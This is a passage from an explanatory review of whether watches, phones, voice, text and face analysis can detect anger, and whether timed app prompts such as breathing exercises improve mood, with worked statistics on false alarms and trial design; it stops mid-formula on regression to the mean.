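A watch shines light into the wrist and measures how much comes back as blood pulses through the skin, a method called photoplethysmography (PPG). Software turns this into heart rate and heart rate variability, the small differences in time between beats. A fast, regular pulse suggests arousal, or bodily activation, but the evidence for inferring anger from arousal is weak.

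*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* (How, Green and Mihailidis, 2023) summarises the laboratory research. In most of the 134 studies in one review, anger raised heart rate and reduced its variability, but fear did much the same. Only the resistance of the blood vessels distinguished the two, rising in anger and falling in fear. A watch that reads the pulse doesn't measure this resistance directly. In another review, of 204 studies, bodily measures identified the type of emotion with only 31.5% accuracy.

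In most of that research, researchers provoke an emotion in a laboratory and then try to identify which one it is. Ruth's watch must first detect whether she is feeling any emotion at all. How and colleagues point out that posture, temperature and exercise also change the pulse. They used films, pictures, statements and memories to provoke emotions in 32 people, ten with a brain injury, and recorded their pulses on two days. The recordings differed most between people, less between days, and least between emotions. Some features of the pulse separated anger from other states, but they varied in how stable they were across people and days.

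Heat and frustration can both raise a person's heart rate. In *A mixed‐methods investigation of a digital mental health tool*, a participant with anger after trauma described checking their heart rate "on the hot days in the city or when I was frustrated" and then trying to bring it down. The participant knew which was the cause, but a system could not have told from heart rate alone.

A watch can also mistake excitement for stress. *Are you stressed or just excited?* followed 95 students in the Netherlands for 28 days, asking about their emotions five times a day while a Garmin watch calculated a "stress score" from 0 to 100 based on heart rate variability. The score was associated with positive emotions of moderate and high intensity, but not with negative ones. Van der Mee, the first author, told VU Amsterdam that when her husband plays a video game, his heart rate rises because he is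 excited, and the watch can't distinguish that from stress.

A larger study, of stress rather than anger, found almost no link between a smartwatch's stress score and the stress people reported. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues analysed the stress ratings of 730 students who wore a Garmin watch for three months and answered up to four surveys a day. When a student's rating rose by one point on a seven-point scale, the watch's score rose by an average of 0.49 points out of 100. Going from "not at all" stressed to "very much" would therefore raise the score by about three points. The link varied between students and was negative for many.

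Garmin's software gives no stress score while it detects physical activity. This avoids some false alarms when Ruth climbs the stairs, but it also means that the watch gives no score if she reacts to the email by pacing the corridor. *Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* warns that posture and time of day may still affect the scores.

Better software has not solved the problem. In *Take it Personally*, Kunc, Kazienko and Saganowski (2026) trained a neural network on millions of ten-second pulse recordings from everyday life, then tested whether it could detect intense emotion of any kind in 24 other people. They used the F1 score, which falls when a system misses cases or raises false alarms. Random guessing scored 0.46, and the networks scored between 0.45 and 0.48 on people they had no data from. A network trained only on a person's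 own earlier answers scored 0.54 on later days, compared with 0.49 for guessing.

The same pretrained network distinguished moving from sitting still in everyday life with a score of up to 0.88, so the pulse recordings contained usable information. The emotion test was probably harder than ordinary use in one respect, because an earlier detector had chosen many of the moments when people answered, and even the calm moments may have produced signals that resembled emotion. *Measuring affective state* combined several sensors over a longer period. Its personal models also outperformed general ones, but their predictions correlated only 0.28 with how pleasant people said they felt and 0.36 with how aroused they said they felt.

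Predictions of aggressive behavior look better. Researchers often measure them by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Using Wearables in Mental Health Care for Children and Adolescents* describes a study of 20 autistic young people in which models used three minutes of wristband data to predict aggression towards others one minute ahead. The AUC was 0.71 for a general model and 0.84 for personal ones. A later study of 70 young people reached an AUC of 0.80 when predicting aggression three minutes ahead.

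But the wristbands also recorded movement, and a person may become visibly restless before hitting someone. Detecting anger that doesn't lead to violence is a different task. Smaller studies have also found mixed results for heart rate. *Using Wearable Technology to Predict the Occurrence of Severe Behavior Problems* includes one study in which heart rate rose just before three adults injured themselves, and another in which a raised heart rate was not associated with three children's emotional outbursts.

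### The Melbourne test of anger prediction

Researchers at the University of Melbourne set out to predict anger itself. In *Ambulatory assessment to predict problem anger in trauma-affected adults*, Metcalf, Finlayson-Short and colleagues (2022) planned to follow about 100 Australian adults for ten days. Participants would have experienced a traumatic event and have problem anger, meaning anger that escalates quickly and harms the person's life or relationships. They would wear a Garmin device and answer questions four times a day, including "Rate the overall intensity of the anger or irritability you feel right now", on a scale from 1 to 10. The researchers excluded people with a recent history of significant violence.

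Metcalf, Lamb and colleagues, in *Predicting high anger intensity using ecological momentary assessment and wearable-derived physiological data*, published the results in 2025. They counted a rating of 7 or more as high anger and tried to predict it from the watch's stress scores in the ten minutes before each answer. They reduced those scores to five summaries, such as their average, their change from first to last, and how sharply they fluctuated. The main model then had this form:

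log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *u* + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₅*x*₅

Here *p* is the probability of high anger, *x*₁ to *x*₅ are the five summaries, and *b*₁ to *b*₅ are their weights. The term *u* differs by participant and represents how often that person tends to report high anger, regardless of the watch data.

The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.90 depending on how the data were divided for testing. Much of this performance may come from *u*. All 161 reports of high anger came from 35 of the 84 participants. If one participant is often furious and another never is, the model can rank most of their moments correctly using only the wearer's identity.

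The weights support the same conclusion. On average, an increase of one standard deviation in a summary changed the odds of high anger by at most 8%, and for four of the five summaries it lowered them slightly. These estimates were very uncertain. A fair test of the watch would compare the full model with one that contained only *a* and *u*, since an app could learn who is anger-prone from a questionnaire on the first day.

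Metcalf and colleagues warn that their performance figures may be too optimistic because high anger was rare, at 13.8% of usable answers. In one test of 75 answers, eight were high in anger. The model flagged six of those eight, but also 20 of the other 67, so only 23% of the answers it flagged (six of 26) were high in anger.

Only 1,166 (30%) of the 3,842 questions sent produced both an anger rating and enough watch data for the model to use. The missing data was often due to technical faults rather than people not wearing the watch.

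### Phone use, voice and text

A phone can record where Ruth goes, which apps she opens and how often she calls or writes to people. None of this directly measures emotion, so a system has to learn which patterns tend to accompany which moods. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions MoodScope, an early system that inferred mood from phone use. Asselbergs and colleagues (2016) tried a similar approach with 27 students, but their predictions were worse than naive ones that ignored the phone data. PULSE did better with phone data from cancer survivors, but it predicted whether they wanted to feel different, not whether they were angry.

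Voice systems measure pitch, loudness, speed and tone, and learn which combinations listeners call angry. Acted recordings make anger too easy to detect because actors exaggerate. In a 2025 challenge, teams classified clips from real podcasts into eight emotional categories. Feng and colleagues, who built one of the best entries, reported an average F1 score only a little above 0.4 out of 1 across the categories. Even a perfect score would have meant only that the system agreed with listeners. If Ruth is angry with her colleague but speaks with icy politeness on the phone, listeners might well label the call neutral.

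Text has the same problem. For GoEmotions, a 2020 dataset, Demszky and colleagues had readers judge which emotions were expressed in each of about 58,000 Reddit comments. Their model scored 0.47 for anger and 0.34 for annoyance, the milder state that would come up more often in an app like Ruth's. Language models have improved greatly since then. GPT-4, released in 2023, outperformed 89% of human participants on a text-based test of emotional understanding cited by Liu and colleagues, and current models are much stronger. But understanding a written scene that includes all the relevant facts is easier than knowing how Ruth feels when she answers the email with "Thanks for flagging!"

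The 45 studies in that review, published up to June 2026, mostly tested text-based tools. Tools that used sensor data often converted it into words before passing it to the model, which can lose information. A description such as "heart rate 104, at work" doesn't explain why the heart rate is 104. Such descriptions help most when they add context that a pulse lacks, such as a calendar entry for a difficult meeting. Only one of the studies used GPT-5, so they provide little evidence of what the latest models can do with a person's full day of data.

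### What a face can show

A camera can measure lowered eyebrows, narrowed eyes and pressed lips. Systems usually label that combination a scowl and treat a scowl as anger. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues examined whether this inference is justified. The inference is justified only if people usually scowl when they are angry and rarely scowl when they are not, across situations and cultures.

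Research has found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but only about 30% of the time. Angry people may also cry, smile or keep their faces still, and people also scowl when they are concentrating or confused. A system that relied on scowls to detect anger would therefore miss most of it, and would also react when someone was reading a complicated claim.

Cowen, Sauter and colleagues replied in *Mapping the Passions* (2019) that the debate had concentrated on six emotions, each with one standard face. They argued that people express many more emotions through combinations of face, voice and posture, so a richer analysis should find stronger links between expression and emotion. In 2021, Cowen and colleagues used a neural network to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found 16 kinds of facial expression that tended to occur in similar situations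 around the world.

That result challenges the idea that expressions are arbitrary or purely local. But as Barrett pointed out in a commentary, the network had learned its categories from the judgements of English-speaking raters in India. The videos also showed the situation rather than what anyone felt, and a person at a wedding may look joyful while feeling miserable.

Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies that measured both emotion and facial expression. The full predicted expression accompanied the emotion in about 13% of cases, or 23% when they included partial expressions. Witkower, Rule and Tracy replied that emotions do reliably occur together with their predicted facial signals. Both sides can be right, because a weak link can still be reliably above chance. A weak link may be enough to support a theory about why expressions evolved, but an app has to decide about one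 person at a particular moment, so misses and false alarms matter more than whether a link exists.

In 2025, Nelson and colleagues found that the best of the general language models they tested identified emotions in photographs of actors about as well as people do. But the actors had posed each emotion on request, using standard expressions that angry people often don't make, so the result doesn't show how accurately the models can tell that someone is actually angry.

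### How rare anger produces false alarms

Even a detector much better than these would often be wrong when it detected anger, because most people are not angry most of the time. Suppose a system checks 1,000 decision points, 50 of which occur when the person is angry. It detects 80% of the angry moments (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 90% of the others (its specificity). It would then find 40 of the 50 angry moments and raise false alarms at 95 of the other 950. Only 40 of its 135 prompts, or about 30%, would reach an angry person.

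With *b* for the share of moments that involve anger, the share of prompts that are right is

(sensitivity × *b*) / (sensitivity × *b* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *b*))

The table applies this to other cases. The second-to-last row uses the detection rates from the Melbourne test with 75 answers. Those rates are rough because the test included only eight cases of high anger.

| Angry moments per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity | Angry moments found | False alarms | Prompts that reach an angry person |
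|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 90% | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 50 | 80% | 95% | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| 50 | 95% | 90% | 47.5 | 95 | 33% |
| 10 | 80% | 90% | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 50 | 75% | 70% | 37.5 | 285 | 12% |
| 370 | 80% | 90% | 296 | 63 | 82% |

Raising specificity from 90% to 95% halves the false alarms, but more than half of the prompts still go to people who aren't angry. Raising sensitivity to 95% instead barely increases the share of prompts that reach angry people, because the number of false alarms stays the same. Designers usually trade sensitivity against specificity, because a stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more anger.

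The number of false alarms a day also depends on how often the system checks. If Ruth's watch checks every ten minutes for 16 hours a day, it reaches 1,000 decision points in a little over ten days. The 95 false alarms expected at 90% specificity would then mean about nine unnecessary prompts a day. A system could limit prompts to a few a day, but each one would be no more likely to be right.

The bottom row shows why results from patients may not apply to the general public. In Neukel and colleagues' study, people with borderline personality disorder and high aggression reported aggressive behavior on 164 of 444 days (37%), compared with five of 448 days (about 1%) in the healthy comparison group. These figures count days with aggression, not moments of anger, but they show how much the base rate can vary. The same detector would be right in 82% of its prompts at a base rate of 37%, but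 in only 7% at a base rate of 1%. If a company tested its system in an anger clinic and then installed it across an insurance office, most of its prompts could become false alarms even though the software had not changed.

### Errors that differ between groups

A system can be much more accurate for some people than for others, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this. In 2018, Rhue ran photographs of about 400 professional basketball players through two commercial face-analysis services. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players on average, even among players who were smiling to a similar degree. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous. Rhue did not know what the players felt, but differences in emotion don't easily explain a gap between players with similar smiles.

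Those products are now old, so her numbers do not apply to current software. Accuracy can also differ by age, as well as by race. Kim, Bryant and colleagues (2021) tested four commercial systems on photographs of younger, middle-aged and older adults showing several emotions, including anger. All four were most accurate for the younger adults and least accurate for the older ones, while differences between men and women were small or absent.

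Instead of a camera, a watch uses PPG, which depends on light passing through skin. Kunc and colleagues note that these sensors can perform differently on darker skin. They excluded people with a body mass index of 30 or more because the signal was too poor. They also excluded people with cardiovascular disease or mental health disorders, and they warn that people in any of these excluded groups should not use emotion detectors trained on healthy participants. This is a problem for anger apps, which are often meant for people with mental health problems.

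Many studies also recruit narrow groups. About 81% of the students in the sample Siepe and colleagues used were women, as were most of the Melbourne participants. Liu and colleagues found that researchers had tested language model tools mainly on young people at universities.

Small differences in specificity between groups have large effects when anger is rare. If the detector in the first row of the table had a specificity of 90% for one group and 85% for another, it would raise 95 false alarms per 1,000 decision points in the first group and about 143 in the second. People in the second group would receive about 50% more unnecessary prompts, even if both groups were angry equally often.

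## Do timed prompts make people feel better?

Sending Ruth a prompt while she is angry does little for her unless the exercise helps. Some researchers test this by comparing people with and without an app after several weeks. Others measure whether a single exercise changes how a person feels by the next time the app asks. Few of these trials have been about anger.

### Effects over weeks and months

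In the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of just-in-time adaptive interventions*, von Lützow, Neuendorf and Scherr (2025) pooled 23 studies of EMIs and JITAIs with 2,563 participants. They took one outcome from each study, which was depression or anxiety in 15 studies and well-being in eight. None of the outcomes was anger. People who used the apps were slightly better off than the control groups, with an effect size (Hedges' g) of 0.15. The 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, was 0.05 to 0.26.

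Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g = *c* × (difference between the groups' average scores) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Here *c* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. Suppose scores on a depression questionnaire have a standard deviation of 8 points. A g of 0.15 then means app users score about 1.2 points better than the control group on average, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.1 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen app user would score better than a randomly chosen control about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the app did nothing. Ruth might not notice such a difference in herself, but it could still be worthwhile across a large workforce if the app is cheap and harmless.

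The apps seemed to reduce symptoms (g = 0.21) more than they improved well-being (g = 0.03), but the difference could easily be due to chance. *Positive changes in daily life?* (Tomczyk and Ewert, 2025) pooled trials of EMIs based on positive psychology and found a larger effect on positive feelings (0.29). That estimate came from only six studies and was borderline statistically significant, so it remains unclear whether these apps increase positive feelings as well as reduce symptoms.

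A trial's result also depends on what the control group receives. In the meta-analysis, the benefit was statistically significant only in the nine studies that gave the control group an alternative intervention (g = 0.16), although an app should look best next to a waiting list or no treatment. But only four of the studies in this comparison used a waiting list, and one used no treatment. Von Lützow and colleagues write that the choice of control group significantly influences the effect, but they found no statistically significant difference between the types of control.

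Only eight of the 23 studies tested what the reviewers classed as JITAIs. The others tested simpler EMIs, some of which arrived at fixed times. The reviewers compared results by type of control group, programme length and outcome, but did not report a separate effect for JITAIs. The pooled figure therefore can't show whether adapting to a person's state adds anything to regular exercises. The reviewers also complain that many studies described their decision rules too poorly for readers to know what triggered the support.

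Von Lützow and colleagues conclude that the benefits last for up to six months, but their follow-up results were calculated without a control group. The calculation compares people in the intervention groups with their own scores before they started, which gives a g of 0.92 after one month and 0.45 after three to six months. These results look much more impressive than the main one, but people often join a trial when they feel unusually bad and feel better later whatever they do.

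At the end of the programmes, the effect was 0.35 for those shorter than six weeks and 0.41 for longer ones. Both are well above the pooled 0.15, so they too appear to be changes within the intervention groups. If those groups improved by about 0.4, but only 0.15 more than the control groups, most of their improvement would have happened without the app.

The reviewers judged one study to be at low risk of bias, 18 to raise some concerns and four to be at high risk. The usual problems were that people didn't use the app as intended or dropped out. Dropout can make an app seem better than it is, because if the people it annoys leave the study, those who remain will look more satisfied and perhaps healthier than the people who started. Von Lützow and colleagues rated the certainty of the main result as low.

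*Brief Digital Interventions for Psychological Distress* (Newby, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial published too late for the meta-analysis. For two weeks, 1,282 distressed students answered daily EMA questions about how they felt. A contextual bandit then assigned each student to two weeks of physical activity, mindfulness, sleep advice or, as a control, more EMA. Comparing the exercises with continued EMA makes researchers less likely to credit them with any benefit that comes from answering the questions.

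Among severely distressed students, physical activity reduced depression, anxiety and stress by 0.62 standard deviations more than continued EMA did, and mindfulness by 0.53 more. Among mildly distressed students, physical activity (0.58) and sleep advice (0.47) also did better than continued EMA. The groups did not differ significantly among moderately distressed students, which is hard to explain if the programmes work for both mild and severe distress. The estimates are imprecise because the bandit assigned only 93 students to the control group, 29 of them severely distressed. For physical activity in the severe group, the confidence interval ran from 0.23 to 1.02.

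These effects are several times larger than the pooled 0.15, but they come from two-week self-guided programmes. The algorithm chose once for each student, and the comparison did not depend on how the student felt at any particular moment.

### How a micro-randomised trial works

Researchers can measure the effect of a single prompt with a micro-randomised trial, which randomises each person again at every decision point. Suppose Ruth's app is part of one. Whenever she answers above 80, the software chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to show the breathing exercise. Over several months she gives 40 such answers, averaging 86. Her next answer averages 50 after the 20 that led to an exercise and 54 after the 20 that did not.

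Her irritation fell by 36 points when the app offered the exercise and by 32 points when it did nothing, so the estimated effect of the offer is a reduction of 4 points. A researcher who looked only at her answers before and after each exercise would have attributed all 36 points to the breathing. Because a coin flip decided whether the app offered the exercise, the two sets of moments should be alike on average in everything else, including how unfair the emails were.

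With many participants, a statistical model makes this comparison within each person and averages it across people. Participants "act as their own controls", as Laure, Engels and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimization of a Transdiagnostic Mobile Emotion Regulation Intervention for University Students*. Some researchers call the result a causal excursion effect, because it describes a momentary departure from what the system would otherwise have done.

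The 4 points are the effect of offering the exercise, whether or not Ruth does it. If she completes half of the exercises and an ignored offer changes nothing, completing one lowers her irritation by 8 points. Comparing the exercises she completed with those she skipped could be misleading, because a coin toss didn't determine which ones she skipped. She may complete them on quiet afternoons and ignore them during rows, and then the exercise would look good because the afternoons were quiet.

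An exercise can also affect later comparison moments. If a breathing exercise at 9:40 keeps Ruth calmer until noon, she will also report feeling calmer at 11:40, when she gets no exercise, and the difference between the two kinds of moment will shrink. Micro-randomised trials are therefore best at detecting brief effects. They can't establish on their own that a person is better off by the spring, because every participant has received the same mixture of prompts by then.

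### Soon after an exercise

ROOM, an app from Erasmus University Rotterdam, offers students short exercises based on mindfulness, self-compassion and other therapeutic approaches. Under the trial plan by Laure and colleagues, the app would prompt students twice a day for three weeks to rate their emotions, then give them either a randomly chosen exercise or a snippet of health information. Since students got something to read either way, the researchers could separate the effect of the exercise from the effect of getting a message. The prompts were unsolicited when they arrived, but no particular emotion triggered them.

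*Optimization of a Mobile Transdiagnostic Emotion Regulation Intervention for University Students* reports the results of the ROOM trial for 161 students, 82% of them women. Positive emotions rose and negative emotions fell after the exercises, which are the changes the trial was designed to detect. The effect on positive emotions faded over the three weeks, while the effect on negative emotions remained stable. Students could tell an exercise from a health fact, so some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

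Laure told Erasmus Magazine, in *ROOM has no clear impact on the long term*, that students felt better straight after an exercise but that "after three months we saw no clear impact". Stress did fall among students who used the app a lot. But students chose how much to use it, and those whose stress was already easing may have found it easier to keep going.

*Addressing mental health with daily-life ecological momentary interventions (ALERT)* (2026) compared four kinds of exercise in 72 people at increased risk of mental disorders. For 16 days, participants rated their feelings at four semi-random moments a day and again 30 minutes after each of those moments. The software picked two of the four moments at random and gave participants an exercise immediately after the first rating. Each person could receive up to 32 exercises, without having asked for them at that moment.

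| Exercise | Positive feelings | Negative feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | Rose | Fell |
| Savouring (dwelling on something pleasant) | Rose | Fell |
| Acceptance (letting a feeling be there without fighting it) | Rose | Fell only when they were already high |
| Reappraisal | No improvement | No improvement |

The last row raises doubts about an app that might ask Ruth to reread the email as something a frightened man wrote. Reappraisal works in many laboratory experiments, but there the experimenter usually supplies the upsetting event and gives people time to think about it. In daily life, people have to find their own new interpretation while doing something else. An exercise may also make them go back over a bad event they had stopped thinking about. Either would explain the result, but the trial doesn't show which is right. Half an hour may also be too short for a new interpretation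 to take effect.

Participants also reported fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety at the end of the 16 days. But everyone received all four exercises, so there was no untreated group to show how much they would have improved anyway.

Oba, Takano and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-Time Delivery of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Exercises*, tested rules very similar to those in Ruth's app. Eight Japanese adults rated their stress from 0 to 100 three times a day. The app recommended nothing for a rating below 40, a breathing exercise for 40 to 59, a mindfulness exercise for 60 to 79, and a muscle relaxation exercise for 80 or more. The researchers saved more demanding exercises, such as reappraising an event, for the evening because they expected people to find them too much effort in the middle of a stressful day.

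Average stress fell from 48 before an exercise to 42 afterwards but, like Ruth's drop from 84 to 45, this could have happened without the exercise. For a stronger comparison, Oba and colleagues started the exercises on a randomly chosen day for each person, after one to two weeks of ratings alone. Reported stress was lower once the exercises had started, by more than chance would easily produce (p = 0.005), although the drop was less clear for each person separately. The study had only eight people and did not test other rules for choosing exercises, so it could not show whether matching the exercise to the level of stress helped. The researchers call some of their rules "somewhat" arbitrary.

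### A few hours later

Studies with a longer gap before the next rating have mostly found no effect. AI4U, a German training programme for people aged 14 to 25, offers short breathing, imagery and self-compassion exercises after EMA questions. *Promoting Psychological Resilience and Well-Being in Youth* (2026) combined data from three AI4U trials with 170 participants, who answered 13,059 sets of questions and started 6,667 of the suggested exercises. On average, participants completed the next questionnaire 167 minutes after the exercise.

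People who started an exercise felt no better nearly three hours later than they did after moments when they hadn't started one. The estimated difference was 0.00 for positive feelings, −0.03 for negative feelings and 0.01 for stress, with narrow confidence intervals. If the comparison is fair, any average benefit by that point was trivial at most.

The comparison may not be fair, though. The AI4U trials randomised how the app chose an exercise, not whether it gave one, and participants decided whether to start it. They may have started exercises when they expected a difficult afternoon, which would hide a benefit, or when they had a free half hour, which would exaggerate one. The analysts adjusted for how people felt beforehand, and found much the same result when they separated declined suggestions from moments when the app made none. But they could not adjust for things the app had not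 recorded.

Many participants also had little room to improve. Their negative feelings averaged 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 7, already close to the bottom, and the trials excluded people with a current mental health diagnosis.

EMIcompass, an earlier programme from the same institute in Mannheim, offered exercises at worse moments to young people who already had mental health problems. Its app suggested an exercise when participants rated their negative feelings as high or reported an unpleasant event. The seven questions about negative feelings included "I feel angry" and others about guilt, insecurity, anxiety and low mood, so anger could be part of the reason someone got an exercise. Participants also had sessions with a psychologist, who taught them the techniques that the app later suggested.

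*Proximal Effects of a Transdiagnostic, Ecological Momentary Intervention for Enhancing Resilience* (2026) analysed 37 participants in that programme. Their negative feelings and stress were slightly lower at the next questionnaire when they had completed the exercise than when they had not, but the confidence intervals all included zero. Completing an exercise was again voluntary. The result is weak evidence either way, because it is compatible with both a useful effect and no effect.

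A 2025 preprint, *Just-in-time adaptive interventions to improve positive emotions in daily life*, avoids the problem of voluntary exercises by randomising participants. All 142 students answered questions five times a day for two 15-day periods. In the second period, 72 also received short positive psychology exercises whenever their positive emotions were unusually high or low compared with their own earlier answers.

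The exercises had no significant effect on momentary positive or negative emotions, or on later well-being, depressive symptoms or loss of pleasure. Positive emotions did rise more steeply from the first period to the second among students who received exercises, but the researchers concluded that the system was "not universally effective". Most students said they liked it, but that is poor evidence that it helped them.

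One explanation for the whole pattern is that the exercises help only briefly. ROOM found an effect straight after an exercise and ALERT found one within half an hour, while the AI4U analysis found none after nearly three hours. The AI4U analysis also describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues, in which 25 patients hospitalised for suicidal thoughts or behavior felt less negative directly after practising a skill. But ROOM and ALERT also randomised the exercises, while the AI4U and EMIcompass analyses compared moments that people had chosen. Expectation is also likely to influence ratings more when people have just finished an exercise. Researchers could settle this by randomising both the exercise and the delay before the next question.

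A brief effect could still matter for anger. If ten calmer minutes keep Ruth from sending a furious reply, the benefit lasts long after the effect on her mood has faded. These trials did not measure that kind of benefit because participants reported how they felt, not what they did next.

### Choosing the exercise by algorithm

The AI4U trials were designed to test whether a learning algorithm chooses exercises better than random selection does. *A machine learning-based ecological momentary intervention for mental health promotion in youth* (Rauschenberg, Schirmbeck and colleagues, 2026) reports the first of the three trials. At each decision point, participants received an exercise, and the software randomly determined whether the algorithm chose it or it was picked at random.

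The algorithm was a neural network trained on each participant's own answers, and the researchers retrained it every night. It chose in four steps:

1. It took the participant's latest answers to 15 questions, about feelings such as worry, stress and loneliness as well as energy and concentration.
2. For each available exercise, it simulated how the next six sets of answers, covering about a day, would turn out.
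3. It averaged the predicted answers into one score per exercise, with higher scores for better predicted states.
4. It converted the scores into probabilities and drew an exercise accordingly, so that exercises with higher scores came up more often.

The researchers analysed 42 of the 49 participants who entered the randomised phase. They measured resilience by agreement, on a seven-point scale, with the statement "I can handle all the difficulties that I may encounter". Resilience was 0.147 points higher after the algorithm's choices than after random ones (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.290). Positive and negative feelings did not improve.

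This is a small gain on one of three outcomes. If the algorithm had no effect and the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one such "significant" result would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The later analysis of all three trials did not test the algorithm, so it can't confirm or contradict the result. Rauschenberg and colleagues treat their finding as a first signal. They had planned for 60 participants, and a server problem removed six from the analysis.

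The fourth step may also have made the algorithm's choices hard to distinguish from random ones. It used a softmax function, which gives exercise *i* with score *s*ᵢ the probability

Pᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the exercises. Suppose there are seven, and the best one scores 0.2 points higher than the other six, which all score the same. Its probability is then e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + 6), or about 17%, compared with 14% under random selection. Even if it scored a full point higher, it would come up only 31% of the time. If the predicted scores were as close together as the small effects in these trials suggest, the algorithm and the lottery would have made very similar choices, and even accurate predictions could hardly have made a difference.

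The gain in resilience also doesn't show that the algorithm chose exercises that suited each person. It might have offered more of the exercises that help most people, in which case a designer could get the same benefit by dropping the weak ones. To test personal matching, researchers would need to compare the algorithm with a rule that always offers the exercises with the best average results.

### Does good timing add anything?

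An exercise can help equally whenever it is offered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a two-minute breathing exercise lowers Ruth's next answer by 4 points whether she starts at 30 or at 84. A trial that offers the exercise only above 80 will find a benefit, and its designers may credit the trigger, even though the exercise would have helped just as much when she was calm. If the exercise instead lowered her next answer by 6 points when she started above 80 and by only 1 point otherwise, the same trial would again find a benefit, but 5 of the 6 points would be due to the timing.

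To distinguish these cases, researchers have to randomise exercises at calm moments too, or compare people whose prompts are timed to their feelings with people who get the same number of prompts at other times. The studies above made different comparisons.

| Study | What the researchers compared | What randomisation decided | What the comparison can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOM | An exercise with health information | The content of each prompt | The exercise |
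| ALERT | An exercise with none, at semi-random moments | Which moments had an exercise | The exercise, and whether it works better at bad moments |
| Rauschenberg and colleagues (AI4U) | The algorithm's choice with a random choice | How the app chose | The choice of exercise |
| AI4U secondary analysis | Starting an exercise with not starting one | Nothing relevant | The exercise, mixed with people's reasons for starting it |
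| EMIcompass analysis | Completing an exercise with not completing it, at bad moments | Nothing relevant | The exercise at bad moments, mixed with people's reasons for completing it |
| JITAI preprint | Students with and without triggered exercises | Who received them | Exercise, timing and tailoring together |
| Oba and colleagues | Stress before and after the exercises began | The starting day | Exercise, timing and tailoring together |
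| Newby and colleagues | Two-week programmes with continued EMA | Each student's programme, through the bandit | The programme |

None of these studies compared prompts triggered by an emotion with the same prompts sent at other times, so none shows directly that good timing helps. Some indirect evidence suggests it might.

The most relevant evidence comes from a trial with medical interns by NeCamp and colleagues, which Laure and colleagues summarise. Messages helped when interns were in a low mood, had slept badly or had been less active, but had a negative effect when they were doing well. If that result holds elsewhere, a badly timed prompt can do harm. The trial looked at general mood, sleep and activity, so designers can't use it to decide when to interrupt someone who is angry.

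In ALERT, the acceptance exercise reduced negative feelings only when they were already high. Natural recovery doesn't explain the difference, because the trial randomised the exercises and people who felt equally bad but received none had the same chance to recover by themselves. However, only one of the four exercises showed this pattern, and negative feelings that are already low have little room to fall. *Positive effects of brief body exercises on mood* reports that the effect of short physical exercises also depended on how negative people's mood was beforehand, and argues that this makes it practical to pick better moments for the exercises.

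The AI4U secondary analysis found much less support. Its analysts expected exercises to help most when people felt worst, but only the results for negative feelings leaned that way, and only slightly. For stress and positive feelings, exercises looked a little better when people were already less stressed or in a good mood. All of these differences were tiny, around a tenth of a standard deviation.

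Other studies compare times of day. In *The effect of cognitive behavioral therapy text messages on mood*, Arévalo Avalos, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that messages sent between 3 and 6 pm improved mood more than those sent between 9 am and noon. Laure and colleagues describe another trial, among first-generation university students, in which evening exercises predicted larger falls in distress than morning ones. Designers can use such results without detecting emotion. The results may partly reflect daily rhythms, because if people feel better at 4 pm than at 10 am, their ratings soon after an afternoon message will be higher even if the message has no effect.

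In the experiment where a language model helped people with difficult factual questions, well-timed help clearly worked better than badly timed help. None of these trials tests timing as directly for emotion, partly because such a test would have to be large. If half of all moments are bad ones, an estimate of how much more an exercise helps at bad moments than at calm ones has twice the margin of error of an estimate of its average effect. Researchers need about four times as many observations to make up for that, and even more if the bad moments are rare, as moments of anger usually are.

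## Do timed prompts reduce anger?

As of early December 2026, nobody has published results from a trial of prompts triggered specifically by anger. In EMIcompass, anger was one of the negative feelings that could lead to an exercise, but the analysts combined it with the others. Researchers have tested parts of such a system separately, often in people whose anger causes them serious trouble.

### Ten days of questions and stress alerts

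In *A mixed‐methods investigation of a digital mental health tool*, the Melbourne researchers who tried to predict anger from watch data also checked whether their participants became less angry. They enrolled 98 adults who had experienced trauma, about 80% of them women. All scored at least 12 on a five-question scale of problem anger that runs from 5 to 25.

For ten days, an app asked participants four times a day how often and how intensely they had been angry, and whether they had shouted or done things like slam doors. A Garmin watch alerted them when their stress score was high. The questions and alerts came unrequested but included no advice, and participants could not look back at their data.

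Among the 89 people who completed the final questionnaire, average problem anger fell from 15.94 to 13.08, a large change (d = −0.81), but it was still above the cut-off of 12. Some participants credited the questions. One said that when they were getting angry, a check-in "just pulled me out" and helped them make better decisions. If they were right, answering the questions reduced the anger the questions were meant to measure, an effect called measurement reactivity.

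But without a control group, the study can't show how much of the fall was due to the app and watch. The researchers accepted only people above the cut-off, and a group chosen for high scores tends to score closer to its usual level the next time, which is called regression to the mean. If scores vary about as much on both occasions, the expected second average is

*m* + *r* × (*x* − *m*)

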